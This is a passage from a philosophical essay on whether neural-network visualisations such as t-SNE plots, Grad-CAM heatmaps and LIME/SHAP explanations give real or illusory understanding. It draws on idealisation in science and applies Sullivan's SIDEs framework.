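The objection to these pictures has to be that they leave out the reasons for a network's output. The toy PCA plot described earlier accurately showed 99.8% of the variance but omitted the one number that determined the output. Rudin makes the same complaint about heatmaps, which show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. She prints two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that the same map would support an absurd label equally well.

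The revised charge, that the pictures mislead by omission, is harder to prove. An omission misleads only people who think the picture is complete, whereas a false reason misleads anyone who believes it. Someone who knows that Grad-CAM shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, but not what the network detected there, can safely use the map to locate those parts. Omission is also normal in science, and Fleisher answers the accusation that explanations of AI are rationalisations by comparing them with idealised scientific models.

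Some pictures suggest something false rather than just leaving information out. t-SNE can draw a wide gap between two clusters that are barely separate in the hidden space, so a reader who takes the gap for a distance will think the clusters are far apart. A picture can also mislead when someone turns it into an account of how the network works, because that account may describe a different computation from the network's. Friedman and colleagues made a four-dimensional simplification of their bracket-matching network, and testing it on new patterns of brackets showed where it behaved differently from the network. A reader who works out an algorithm from a plot has also proposed a simplified version of the network, but won't know where it fails without testing it.

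### Interpretation before the picture exists

Offert regards reducing a network to a few dimensions as a prior interpretation of it. He says the same of the regularisation used when researchers generate an image to show what a unit in the network responds to.

If the researchers simply search for the image x that gives the highest activation a(x), they often get meaningless noise. So they search for the image that maximises

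a(x) − λR(x)

where R(x) measures how unlike a natural image x is, and λ sets how much that counts. Suppose a noisy image has an activation of 12 and an R of 10, while a landscape has an activation of 8 and an R of 1. With λ = 0 the noise wins by 12 to 8. With λ = 1 the landscape wins by 7 to 2. The published picture is then a landscape, although the unit responds more strongly to noise. An activation atlas involves both kinds of interpretation, since it arranges generated images of this sort with UMAP.

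Offert's deeper worry is that a network's internal states may not correspond to any human concept. He calls such states "non-concepts", which we can describe only in terms of other things. Word embeddings, which represent words as points in space, are a simple example. To find the word that is to "woman" as "king" is to "man", the program computes a point that may lie between words. It can only return a ranked list of the words nearby, and Offert remarks that every such answer is itself an analogy.

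Offert's main example is open_nsfw, a network that Yahoo built to separate pornography from images that are safe to view at work. Gabriel Goh generated images that ranged from the most to the least pornographic according to the network. The least pornographic ones looked pastoral, with hills and streams, although nothing about the idea of "not pornography" suggests a landscape. Goh thought Yahoo had probably used such scenes as negative examples in training. Offert concludes that training had replaced a category defined only by negation with a specific, human and aesthetic idea of what is safe. People who have the network but not its training data can't easily discover this.

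The example is more mixed evidence for Offert's view than he suggests. Goh's images gave people a clue to a real bias in open_nsfw, so heavily regularised pictures did provide some understanding. But Goh also used a second network to keep his images looking natural, and that network may have favoured certain scenery. We can't tell from the images alone how much of the landscape came from open_nsfw.

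Offert advises researchers who need intuitive pictures to show many images rather than present a single one as the representation of an internal state, though he adds that there is no general solution. Showing many images makes it harder to believe that a unit stands for one definite thing. But if the same regulariser produced all of them, they share its bias, just as ten t-SNE plots of the same data share the method's insensitivity to an added constant.

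His argument shows that someone's choices shape every picture of a network, but choices also shape every microscope image and map. Reducing the dimensions doesn't always distort, either. For example, the circle that some networks use for the days of the week fits exactly in a plane. Prior interpretation is therefore a reason to state the choices and test their effects, but it doesn't by itself show that readers come away with an illusion of understanding.

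### Why the feeling of understanding is weak evidence

People who feel that a picture has made sense of a network have little reason, from that feeling alone, to look for what the picture leaves out. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that scientists and lay people alike accept explanations partly because they feel right, and that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Galen must have felt it when he attributed melancholy to black bile, and the alchemists surely felt it about their theories. Darwin was also satisfied with natural selection, and he was right, so the feeling does little to distinguish true theories from false ones.

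Trout attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome obvious once one knows it. This bias could easily affect readers of scatterplots. Few readers will have predicted the layout beforehand, but once an author has coloured the dots by diagnosis, the separation can seem obvious.

Suppose half of all readers understand a network, and the feeling of understanding occurs in 90% of those who do and 70% of those who don't. Among readers with the feeling, the share who understand is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or about 56%. That is only slightly higher than the 50% among all readers, so the feeling is weak evidence. If it occurred in just 10% of the people who don't understand, the share would be 90%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often the feeling occurs without understanding, and readers can't learn that by examining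 their own feelings.

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, defines understanding as an ability. People who understand something can correctly infer what would happen if things were different, and they can show this by controlling the thing, predicting its behaviour or explaining it. The feeling of understanding is a separate mental event. It is useful because complete knowledge of anything would take too long to acquire, and the feeling signals when to stop looking for more information. But the signal is fallible, and it can be absent when someone does understand.

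Ylikoski criticises Trout for relying on a general bias towards overconfidence, which other psychologists have challenged on methodological grounds. He relies instead on Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, which found an effect specific to explanations. One cause they propose, especially relevant to pictures, is that people may confuse what they have in their minds with what they could work out from an object in front of them. A physician looking at a heatmap can see where the colours fall and mistake this for knowledge of how the network reached its diagnosis.

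The experiments tested ordinary people, and Ylikoski extends the conclusion to scientists only as an empirical hypothesis. He gives plausible reasons. Journals give detailed instructions for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. Participants in the experiments could compare their explanations with an expert's, whereas scientists at the edge of knowledge have no expert answer to check, and neither does anyone explaining most trained networks. Scientists also depend on colleagues in other specialities, as when a physician relies on an engineer's plot, and they can't judge those colleagues' understanding by how it feels.

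C. Thi Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, explains why reasonable people might stop thinking too early. We have limited time and attention, so we use confusion as a sign that we should keep thinking and clarity as a sign that we have thought enough. We may therefore fail to scrutinize something because it seems clear. Nguyen describes two sources of this feeling: the pleasure of seeing scattered facts fall into place, and the ease of then sorting new cases and producing explanations. A scatterplot with a few labelled patches could supply both. The viewer sees thousands of unreadable vectors become a handful of groups, and can then account for almost any new dot by naming the patch it falls in.

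Nguyen thinks the danger is greatest where mistakes have no obvious consequences. An engineer with a bad theory of bridges finds out when the bridges collapse, but misinterpreting a plot of hidden states causes no comparable failure. He presents his account as a hypothesis that needs more empirical work. His examples are conspiracy theories and bureaucratic measures such as rankings, so applying his account to pictures of networks is an extrapolation.

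Trout would have researchers ignore the unreliable feeling of understanding and judge explanations by their accuracy. Nguyen objects that this advice suits long-term inquiry by a scientific community better than everyday decisions, in which people need a quick way to tell when to stop investigating. A team with a month to study a network can follow Trout's advice more easily than a physician with patients waiting.

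Henk de Regt replied to Trout in 2004 that understanding is relevant to knowledge even though it depends on people and their purposes. On his view, understanding includes the skill to apply what one knows. Scientists need theories they can work with, so whether they find a theory intelligible matters to science and not only to their comfort. By the same reasoning, a complete and accurate list of a network's weights could give researchers nothing they can use, while a distorted picture might let them form a hypothesis.

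This defends intelligibility but doesn't make the feeling of it reliable. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places Trout's objective view and de Regt's context-dependent view at opposite ends of a spectrum, but observes that both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answer questions and make predictions. Either could accept Carter and colleagues' successful prediction about the baseball as a sign of understanding without having to accept a reader's report that an atlas had made everything clear.

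### Misleading without intent

Nguyen calls an environment epistemically hostile if it exploits people's weaknesses as thinkers, whether or not anyone designed it to. Published plots could form such an environment, and mislead readers without any author lying, if many authors adjust the settings until the groups look well separated, as most of the analysts Jeon and colleagues interviewed had done.

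*When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) distinguishes unintentional deception, which arises from the limits of methods and people's biases, from intentional deception by fabrication, concealment or manipulation. Between them is a grey area in which people knowingly ignore or exploit a method's limits. An author who prints a t-SNE plot without knowing that its gaps are unreliable deceives unintentionally, while one who knows and lets readers draw the wrong conclusion is in the grey area. The plot may be identical in both cases, which illustrates Tekkesinoglu's warning that auditors and regulators will struggle to tell strategic misuse from a good-faith choice.

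Legal scholars have extended the worry to explanations in words. In a 2025 review of Babic and Cohen's article, written for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Nicholson Price points out that users can now ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, but have no better reason to trust its explanation.

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of “Explanations” of AI*, take a more conditional position than the 2021 article, although Theodoros Evgeniou helped to write both. They warn that explanations may create an "illusion of accountability" while the true reasons for decisions go unexamined. But they also say that explanations can be vital, and that what makes one good depends on who needs it and for what. Some of the explanations they criticize are unfaithful to the model, such as one for a refused loan that cites stable employment, which the model doesn't use. Others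 don't suit their audience, such as a chart of SHAP values that a bank gives to a customer with no technical training.

They also distinguish why a system refused someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy, two questions that people easily confuse. A physician could make the same mistake with a heatmap of a mole by treating the bright area as a sign of what makes the mole cancerous. At best, the map helps to explain why the network answered "melanoma".

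## Approximate understanding: the case that a distorted picture can still inform

Scientists knowingly use false models and still learn from them. If pictures of networks work the same way, a picture can distort its network without misleading anyone. Whether this defence succeeds depends on how much truth is needed for understanding and on what each picture distorts.

### The ideal gas law

Philosophers usually illustrate the point with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas:

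PV = nRT

Here R is a constant. The law treats molecules as if they had almost no size and did not attract one another. Real molecules have a size and do attract one another, and the van der Waals equation allows for both:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant a measures the attraction between the molecules of a particular gas, and b measures their size.

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a volume of 24.6 litres, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 1.00 atmosphere. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the molecules' size and their attraction to each other, gives 0.996. In 0.246 litres, the ideal gas law gives 100 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 62. Attraction and size hardly affect the pressure of a thin gas, so someone who ignores them can still correctly explain why halving its volume doubles its pressure, but will get the pressure of a dense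 gas badly wrong.

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute, RIVM, built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms, and the assumption did not last. Both models contain falsehoods. The gas law ignores the attraction between molecules, which barely affects the pressure of a thin gas, but the distance that nitrogen travels from a road directly affects how much pollution the RIVM model attributes to traffic.

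### How much truth understanding requires

The philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks falsehoods can be part of understanding. As Páez explains in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, she calls idealised models "felicitous falsehoods" and requires only that they be "true enough" for the context. On her view, a student can understand a gas by picturing it as tiny elastic balls that never attract one another, even though that picture is false.

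Michael Strevens allows less falsehood. He holds that an idealisation may omit or distort only the factors that make no difference to the outcome. The rest must be true, because understanding why something happened means identifying what made a difference. Setting molecular attraction to zero is therefore harmless for a thin gas, and it even helps, because it shows the reader that attraction doesn't matter there.

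The "quasi-factivists", including Jonathan Kvanvig and Kareem Khalifa, fall between these positions. They require a model to represent its target mostly truthfully. A natural reading is that the central claims must be at least approximately true, while peripheral ones may be false. Kvanvig says that idealised models provide understanding only "in an honorific sense".

The disagreement matters most when a model ignores something that does make a difference. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Will Fleisher discusses an example from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. Vampire bats must feed every night, and those that find blood share some of it with those that found none. To explain how this habit could evolve, biologists use a repeated game in which two players do better in the long run by returning favours. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually.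 Population size and sexual reproduction affect how real bats evolve, and Potochnik argues that biologists leave them out because their effects would obscure the effect of reciprocity.

If she is right about the bats, the model would fail Strevens's condition, applied strictly, but could meet Elgin's. Similarly, Elgin or Potochnik could accept a picture that leaves out real influences on a network's output if the reader wants to see one pattern among many. Strevens could not accept it if the omitted influences affect the output the reader wants to explain.

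"Approximate understanding" is best treated as a loose label for what these views permit, not as an established term, since Fleisher, Sullivan and Páez write mainly about idealisation and degrees of understanding. It can mean understanding something through an approximation, as a physicist may understand a thin gas very well through an approximate law. It can also mean understanding something only in part, as when someone has half learned the more accurate van der Waals equation.

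### Fleisher's defence of imperfect explanations

Fleisher answers the charge of ersatz understanding by appealing to the widespread agreement that idealised models can provide understanding. He grants that an explanation model computes a different function from the black box and does not match it perfectly. But he denies that these two faults make an explanation unlikely to provide significant understanding, because the ideal gas law has both and still provides it. The law describes molecules that do not exist, and it gives wrong pressures outside a certain range.

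Like Ylikoski, he treats understanding as an ability. People understand why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and they can use that information. Understanding comes in degrees, so a layperson can have some of it without knowing what a specialist knows.

Many falsehoods are mistakes, so Fleisher looks for signs that a misrepresentation is an idealisation. An idealisation should make the model simple enough to grasp, indicate which factors make no difference, and focus attention on the patterns that interest the reader. His main example is LIME. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "cat", LIME hides different parts of the photograph, records how the network's outputs change, fits its linear function to those outputs, and greys out the parts with little weight.

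The linear function is simple, and the grey areas mark what made no important difference. LIME also gives more weight to altered inputs close to the original, which focuses the explanation on small changes. A rejected loan applicant benefits more from learning that a slightly higher income would have changed the decision than from learning the effect of a very large change in existing loans.

Flagging is the weakest part of this analogy for pictures. As Fleisher describes it, flagging works because the model contains a value so obviously false that any competent user recognises it as a signal. People who learn the gas law in a physics course know that molecules interact, so they don't take the model's value of zero for that interaction literally. But a greyed-out patch of a photograph isn't obviously false, and a viewer could reasonably believe that the network ignored that patch. A newcomer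 is even less likely to recognise the width of a gap in a t-SNE plot as false. A distortion that is a useful signal to a specialist can therefore mislead someone else.

Fleisher acknowledges that it is easy to build a simple model that is plainly wrong. He also accepts that explanation methods often disagree, that people can manipulate some of them, and that successful uses may still be rare. He concludes only that nothing in principle limits these methods to ersatz understanding. He would judge them as scientists judge other models, by how well they fit the evidence and what they help people predict and explain.

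This is a modest conclusion, and failed tests of particular heatmaps do not refute it, just as a bad model in physics does not discredit modelling. But it doesn't support any particular picture either. Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter also noticed that explanation methods resemble scientific models, and they took this as a reason to doubt that most of the methods provide understanding.

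### Sullivan's test for a successful idealisation

Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows only that explanation methods aim at idealisation, not that they achieve it. She proposes a framework for checking, called SIDEs, which separates successful idealisations from deceptive explanations. It examines five features:

- **Purpose:** what the explanation is for, such as understanding a decision or finding out how to reverse it.
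- **Practice:** how the method simplifies or distorts its target, and what justifies doing so.
- **Ideals:** the values that guide the practice, such as keeping only what makes a difference.
- **Rules:** tests that turn those ideals into something people can measure.
- **User-facing explanation:** what the intended reader is given, and whether it makes the purpose and limits clear.

An idealisation succeeds if each feature meets its own standard and all five fit together. The map of the London Underground, which Sullivan uses to explain what an idealisation is, illustrates this fit. Besides omitting detail, the map straightens curved tunnels and spaces the stations in ways that do not match the city. This distortion helps a passenger who wants to know where to change trains, but it may badly mislead someone deciding whether to walk between two stations.

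People can also present an explanation as serving a purpose it wasn't designed for. Some methods tell a rejected loan applicant which change would reverse the decision. If the applicant's gender influenced the decision most, such advice must leave out the main reason, because the applicant can't act on it. Sullivan considers this omission legitimate as long as the applicant knows that the explanation is advice and not an account of what caused the decision.

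To evaluate LIME and SHAP, she assumes as a working hypothesis that they aim at Strevens's kind of idealisation. They should then distort only what makes no difference to the model's decision. She considers three rules for testing this. Let b be the black box and e the explanation model. The *map* rule requires

b(x) = e(x) for every input x

so the two must always give the same answer. This is a strict test of the answers, but it doesn't check the reasons. An explanation could pass by using different features that happen to produce the same results.

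The *elimination* rule tests the reasons. If X is the full set of input features, it requires

b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that e treats as irrelevant

In other words, we should be able to remove any set of features the explanation treats as irrelevant, including all of them at once, without changing the decision. Testing features one at a time isn't enough. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia if an X-ray contains at least one of two shadows, and this X-ray contains both. Removing either shadow alone doesn't change the diagnosis, so a method that removes one at a time may mark both as irrelevant. The elimination rule exposes the mistake because Y can contain both shadows, and removing both changes the diagnosis.

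The *prob* rule weakens either of the other two by requiring it to hold only with a probability above some threshold. This may be enough for an engineer looking for common faults in a model, but a patient or loan applicant usually wants the actual reason for one decision, not the most probable reason.

Sullivan concludes that the leading methods often fail as idealisations of this kind. In one comparison of feature-importance methods, even the best agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse, so these methods fail the map rule. Some would pass a probabilistic version with a threshold of 0.8, but she thinks that threshold may be too low to show that a method has found the causes of a decision.

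Her evidence about elimination is less direct. She knew of no experiment that tested it and relied on studies in which LIME and SHAP explanations hid a model's most important feature or changed greatly after small changes to the input. Experiments that remove the pixels a heatmap ranks highest come close, but a test of elimination would have to remove the pixels it treats as irrelevant. Hooker and colleagues found that blanked-out images are unlike the ones the network learned from, and the test would also have to account for that.

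These failures count against a method only if it is meant to isolate the difference-makers on its own. Sullivan suggests that LIME, SHAP and other methods might succeed together, as part of what philosophers call multiple-model idealisation. Chemists, for example, use two models of chemical bonds with incompatible assumptions because each is useful for different purposes. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and several at once can overwhelm a reader. Sullivan also warns against defending a method by declaring that it follows some new practice without justifying the practice itself.

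An analyst who uses both PCA and t-SNE plots has some protection against the errors of each, provided the analyst knows which plot to trust on which question. A PCA plot cannot exaggerate the distance between two points, while t-SNE can reveal weak clusters that PCA merges.

### Páez on understanding as successful use

Páez asks whether a simple stand-in for a whole model, which he calls a "toy surrogate model", can help people who are not experts. His examples include short checklists and small decision trees. One checklist, designed using 165,000 cases, helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Its rules use only the defendant's age and record of failing to appear in court, yet they performed about as well as random forests trained on 64 features.

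Unlike Fleisher, Páez denies that toy surrogates are idealisations of the usual kinds. Physicists sometimes simplify a calculation they can't yet solve, intending to restore the missing details when they can. Restoring every detail to a surrogate would be pointless, because the result would be the original opaque model. Páez argues that surrogates don't fit Strevens's account either, because it requires one true set of difference-makers, and many surrogates can be equally accurate while relying on different features.

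This second argument seems to prove less than Páez wants. Suppose hospital A's X-rays always carry a small metal marker and hospital B's never do, and that a network predicts disease partly from the marker. One surrogate uses the marker and another uses the general brightness of the image, which also differs between the hospitals. The two may agree with the network equally well on the existing X-rays, so those X-rays can't show which surrogate is right. But we can find out by adding a marker to an X-ray from hospital B, without changing its brightness, and checking whether the network's prediction changes.

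Páez sees a surrogate as a tool whose value depends on whether it helps particular people use and manipulate the target system. In *Axe the X in XAI*, he recommends talking about "understandable" instead of "explainable" AI. He argues that scientific explanations have to be true, which surrogates never fully are, but that understanding requires less. Drawing on Ylikoski and de Regt, he treats understanding as success in using what one knows, such as working out what would have happened under other conditions, or being able to repair, improve or even game the system.

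This standard fits the definition of understanding as an ability to explain and predict, and it shows how a false picture can be valuable. But success on familiar inputs may not carry over to new ones. Friedman and colleagues' four-dimensional proxy worked almost perfectly on familiar bracket patterns but failed on new ones, so anyone who relied on it would have seemed to understand the network until the patterns changed. A fair test of successful use should therefore include cases where rival accounts of the network make different predictions.

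### Functional understanding and the parts of a network

Hatherley and colleagues make a similar case for medicine. They think an explanation can improve functional understanding without reproducing the network's exact reasoning. If functional understanding means knowing which inputs tend to lead to which outputs, the husky experiment by Colin and colleagues supports them. Training with Grad-CAM maps made people much better at predicting the network's labels, although the maps revealed almost nothing about the computation. But that experiment did not concern medicine, and in a study of skin diagnosis by Xu and colleagues, adding a heatmap to the network's prediction barely changed lay people's accuracy. A physician gains functional understanding from a heatmap only if it reveals a pattern that holds for other patients.

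Many interpretations of scatterplots make the stronger assumption that a region, direction or neuron stands for something in particular. The philosopher Eamon Duede doubts that a network's representations divide into local parts of this kind. Fleisher similarly notes that highly accurate deep networks often can't be broken down into parts that correspond to recognisable features. If a network represents "malignant" only through the joint pattern of all 512 numbers in a layer, a researcher would be wrong to give any one of those numbers that label.

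Experiments give some support to both sides. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that most BERT neurons seemed to mean different things in different datasets, as we would expect if meaning were spread across the whole representation. But Gurnee and colleagues found a curve in a language model that represents the number of characters in a line, and confirmed by intervention that the model uses it. So some features do have an identifiable place in a network, though it may be a curve through many neurons rather than a single neuron.

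Even if Duede is right about most representations, people can still gain functional understanding of a network. A person can learn that snow in a photograph makes a network more likely to answer "wolf" without finding the part of the network that represents snow. Duede's doubt applies mainly to claims about how the network works inside, and scatterplots of hidden states encourage such claims more than heatmaps do.

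### Understanding a network and understanding the world through it

Researchers may want to understand a network itself or use it to understand something else, such as skin disease. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can learn about the world from a network whose workings they know only in outline. In her view, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

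She compares networks with the economist Thomas Schelling's simple model of segregation. He placed two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. The model showed that mild preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism. To find out whether such preferences had done so in real cities, researchers needed evidence about how people chose where to live, rather than more knowledge of the program that moved the coins.

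Sullivan then considers three neural networks she regards as equally opaque. One distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the link between the network and the disease is strong, and the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, Deep Patient, predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It appears to rely partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, which makes it a less certain guide to why people become ill.

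In the third case, researchers trained a network to predict sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. When it had five photographs of each person, it identified which of two people was gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and orientation. But the network had also picked up on grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones, so its accuracy was poor evidence for the theory.

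Sullivan thinks we can learn enough about a network's general workings from heatmaps and similar checks to make understanding possible, for instance by finding that it relies on a snowy background. Other philosophers have objected that we know less about these networks than this assumes. A scientist who uses a computer to calculate factorials doesn't need to know how the program does it, because the scientist already knows what a factorial is. Nobody has a comparably short description of the function that a deep network computes. A gradient heatmap describes that function only around one input, and there are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels.

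Part of this dispute is about the word "understanding". A poorly understood network can suggest hypotheses, or show that medical records contain enough information to predict a disease. To explain why the disease occurs, researchers also need to know that the network's success doesn't come from a misleading correlation. When they discover that a network relies on snow, they learn about both the network and its link to the world, so the two kinds of knowledge cannot be entirely separate. Sullivan is still right that complete knowledge of a network would not be enough, because we could know every step by which it arrives at "melanoma" without knowing whether the features it uses have anything to do with cancer.

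People who interpret pictures often move from one kind of understanding to the other without noticing. In the skin-disease plot described earlier, dermatitis and melasma appeared close together, and the paper suggested that they may look alike on the skin. For this inference to hold, the network's hidden states for the two conditions must be similar, which researchers can check in the full space. That similarity must also reflect how the conditions look rather than, say, the lighting in the photographs, which only evidence from outside the plot can establish.

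### Applying the five features to t-SNE and Grad-CAM

Sullivan applies SIDEs to LIME, SHAP and methods that suggest how to reverse a decision. The following assessment extends her framework to t-SNE and Grad-CAM, which she does not discuss. It assumes that a researcher uses t-SNE to look for groups among hidden states, and that a physician uses Grad-CAM to see which parts of an image raised the score for a diagnosis.

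| Feature | t-SNE plot of hidden states | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To see whether inputs form groups | To see which locations raised a class score |
| Practice | Preserves neighbours at the expense of distances | Preserves location and reduces each vector to one number |
| Ideals | The groups should not depend on the lost distances | The colours should match the contributions to the score |
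| Rules | Nearby dots should also be neighbours in the full space | Removing the dark locations should not change the decision |
| User-facing explanation | Should warn that the width of a gap is unreliable | Should warn that dark areas may contain evidence against the class |

t-SNE can be a successful idealisation for its stated purpose. Suppose that 95% of each image's nearest neighbours share its diagnosis in the full hidden space, and 94% do in the plot. The plot then shows nearly correctly how well the diagnoses group together, even if all the distances are wrong. Similarly, the Underground map shows correctly how stations are connected, although it distorts the geography.

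Whether the lost distances matter depends on the researcher's question. Bergam and colleagues showed that a t-SNE plot can stay the same when each hidden state also carries a lot of information that no other shares. If the network's next layer ignores this information, the output doesn't change. t-SNE has then left out something irrelevant to a researcher who wants to know whether that layer can distinguish two diagnoses, just as the gas law leaves out molecular attraction.

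Now suppose the researcher asks how much of each hidden state the diagnosis accounts for. Most of each hidden state is private information, which the plot doesn't show. In the earlier example, this information brought the silhouette score close to zero without changing the plot. The picture and the network are the same as before, but the distortion now affects what the researcher wants to know. Readers who take the wide gap as evidence that diagnosis dominates the hidden state would be misled.

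A t-SNE plot is also unsuitable for checking whether a new image is unlike the training data, because the check depends on how far the image is from everything else, and t-SNE pulls distant points inwards. No scatterplot can establish on its own that the network uses the groups it displays, because that requires intervening on the hidden states.

Grad-CAM does better on the question it was designed to answer, at least in a ResNet-50, where each cell of the full map gives its location's exact contribution to the class score. Once that contribution is fixed, the score is the same whichever of the location's 2,048 numbers produced it. By Strevens's standard, the map is close to a perfect idealisation because it leaves out only details that don't affect the score.

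Removing the negative values from a map can make it fail the elimination rule. Suppose one location on a photograph of a mole adds 5 to the score for melanoma, another subtracts 3, and the score for a harmless mole is 3. The melanoma score is then 2, so the network classifies the mole as harmless. The melanoma map highlights the location that added 5 and leaves the other dark. But removing the dark location's contribution, with nothing else changed, would raise the melanoma score to 5 and change the classification. A physician therefore cannot see from the map why the network did not classify the mole as melanoma.

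Another problem is that two photographs with identical maps for "dog" can get different labels, because the label depends on how the class scores compare. A map of the difference between two scores can distinguish the photographs. Suppose a network has two features at a single location, and its "dog" score is their sum while its "cat" score is twice the first feature. Activations of (4, 0) and (0, 4) both give a dog score of 4, but they give cat scores of 8 and 0. A map of the dog score minus the cat score would have values of −4 and 4, if it kept the negative value.

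Grad-CAM also discards the identity of the features, so a physician can't tell whether a bright area reflects the irregular border of a mole or a hair lying across it. This may not matter if the physician only wants to check that the network responded to the mole and not to the background, although each cell covers a fairly large patch of the image. But to judge whether the network's reason is a good one, the physician needs to know which features it used.

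Whether an omission is acceptable or deceptive can depend on what users are told about it. Potochnik's bat example suggests that a model may leave out real difference-makers if its users know what it is meant to isolate, and Sullivan makes a similar allowance for advice to loan applicants. If a physician knows that dark areas may contain evidence against melanoma, they can ask for a map that keeps the negative values. Otherwise, they may conclude that nothing in the image counted against the diagnosis.
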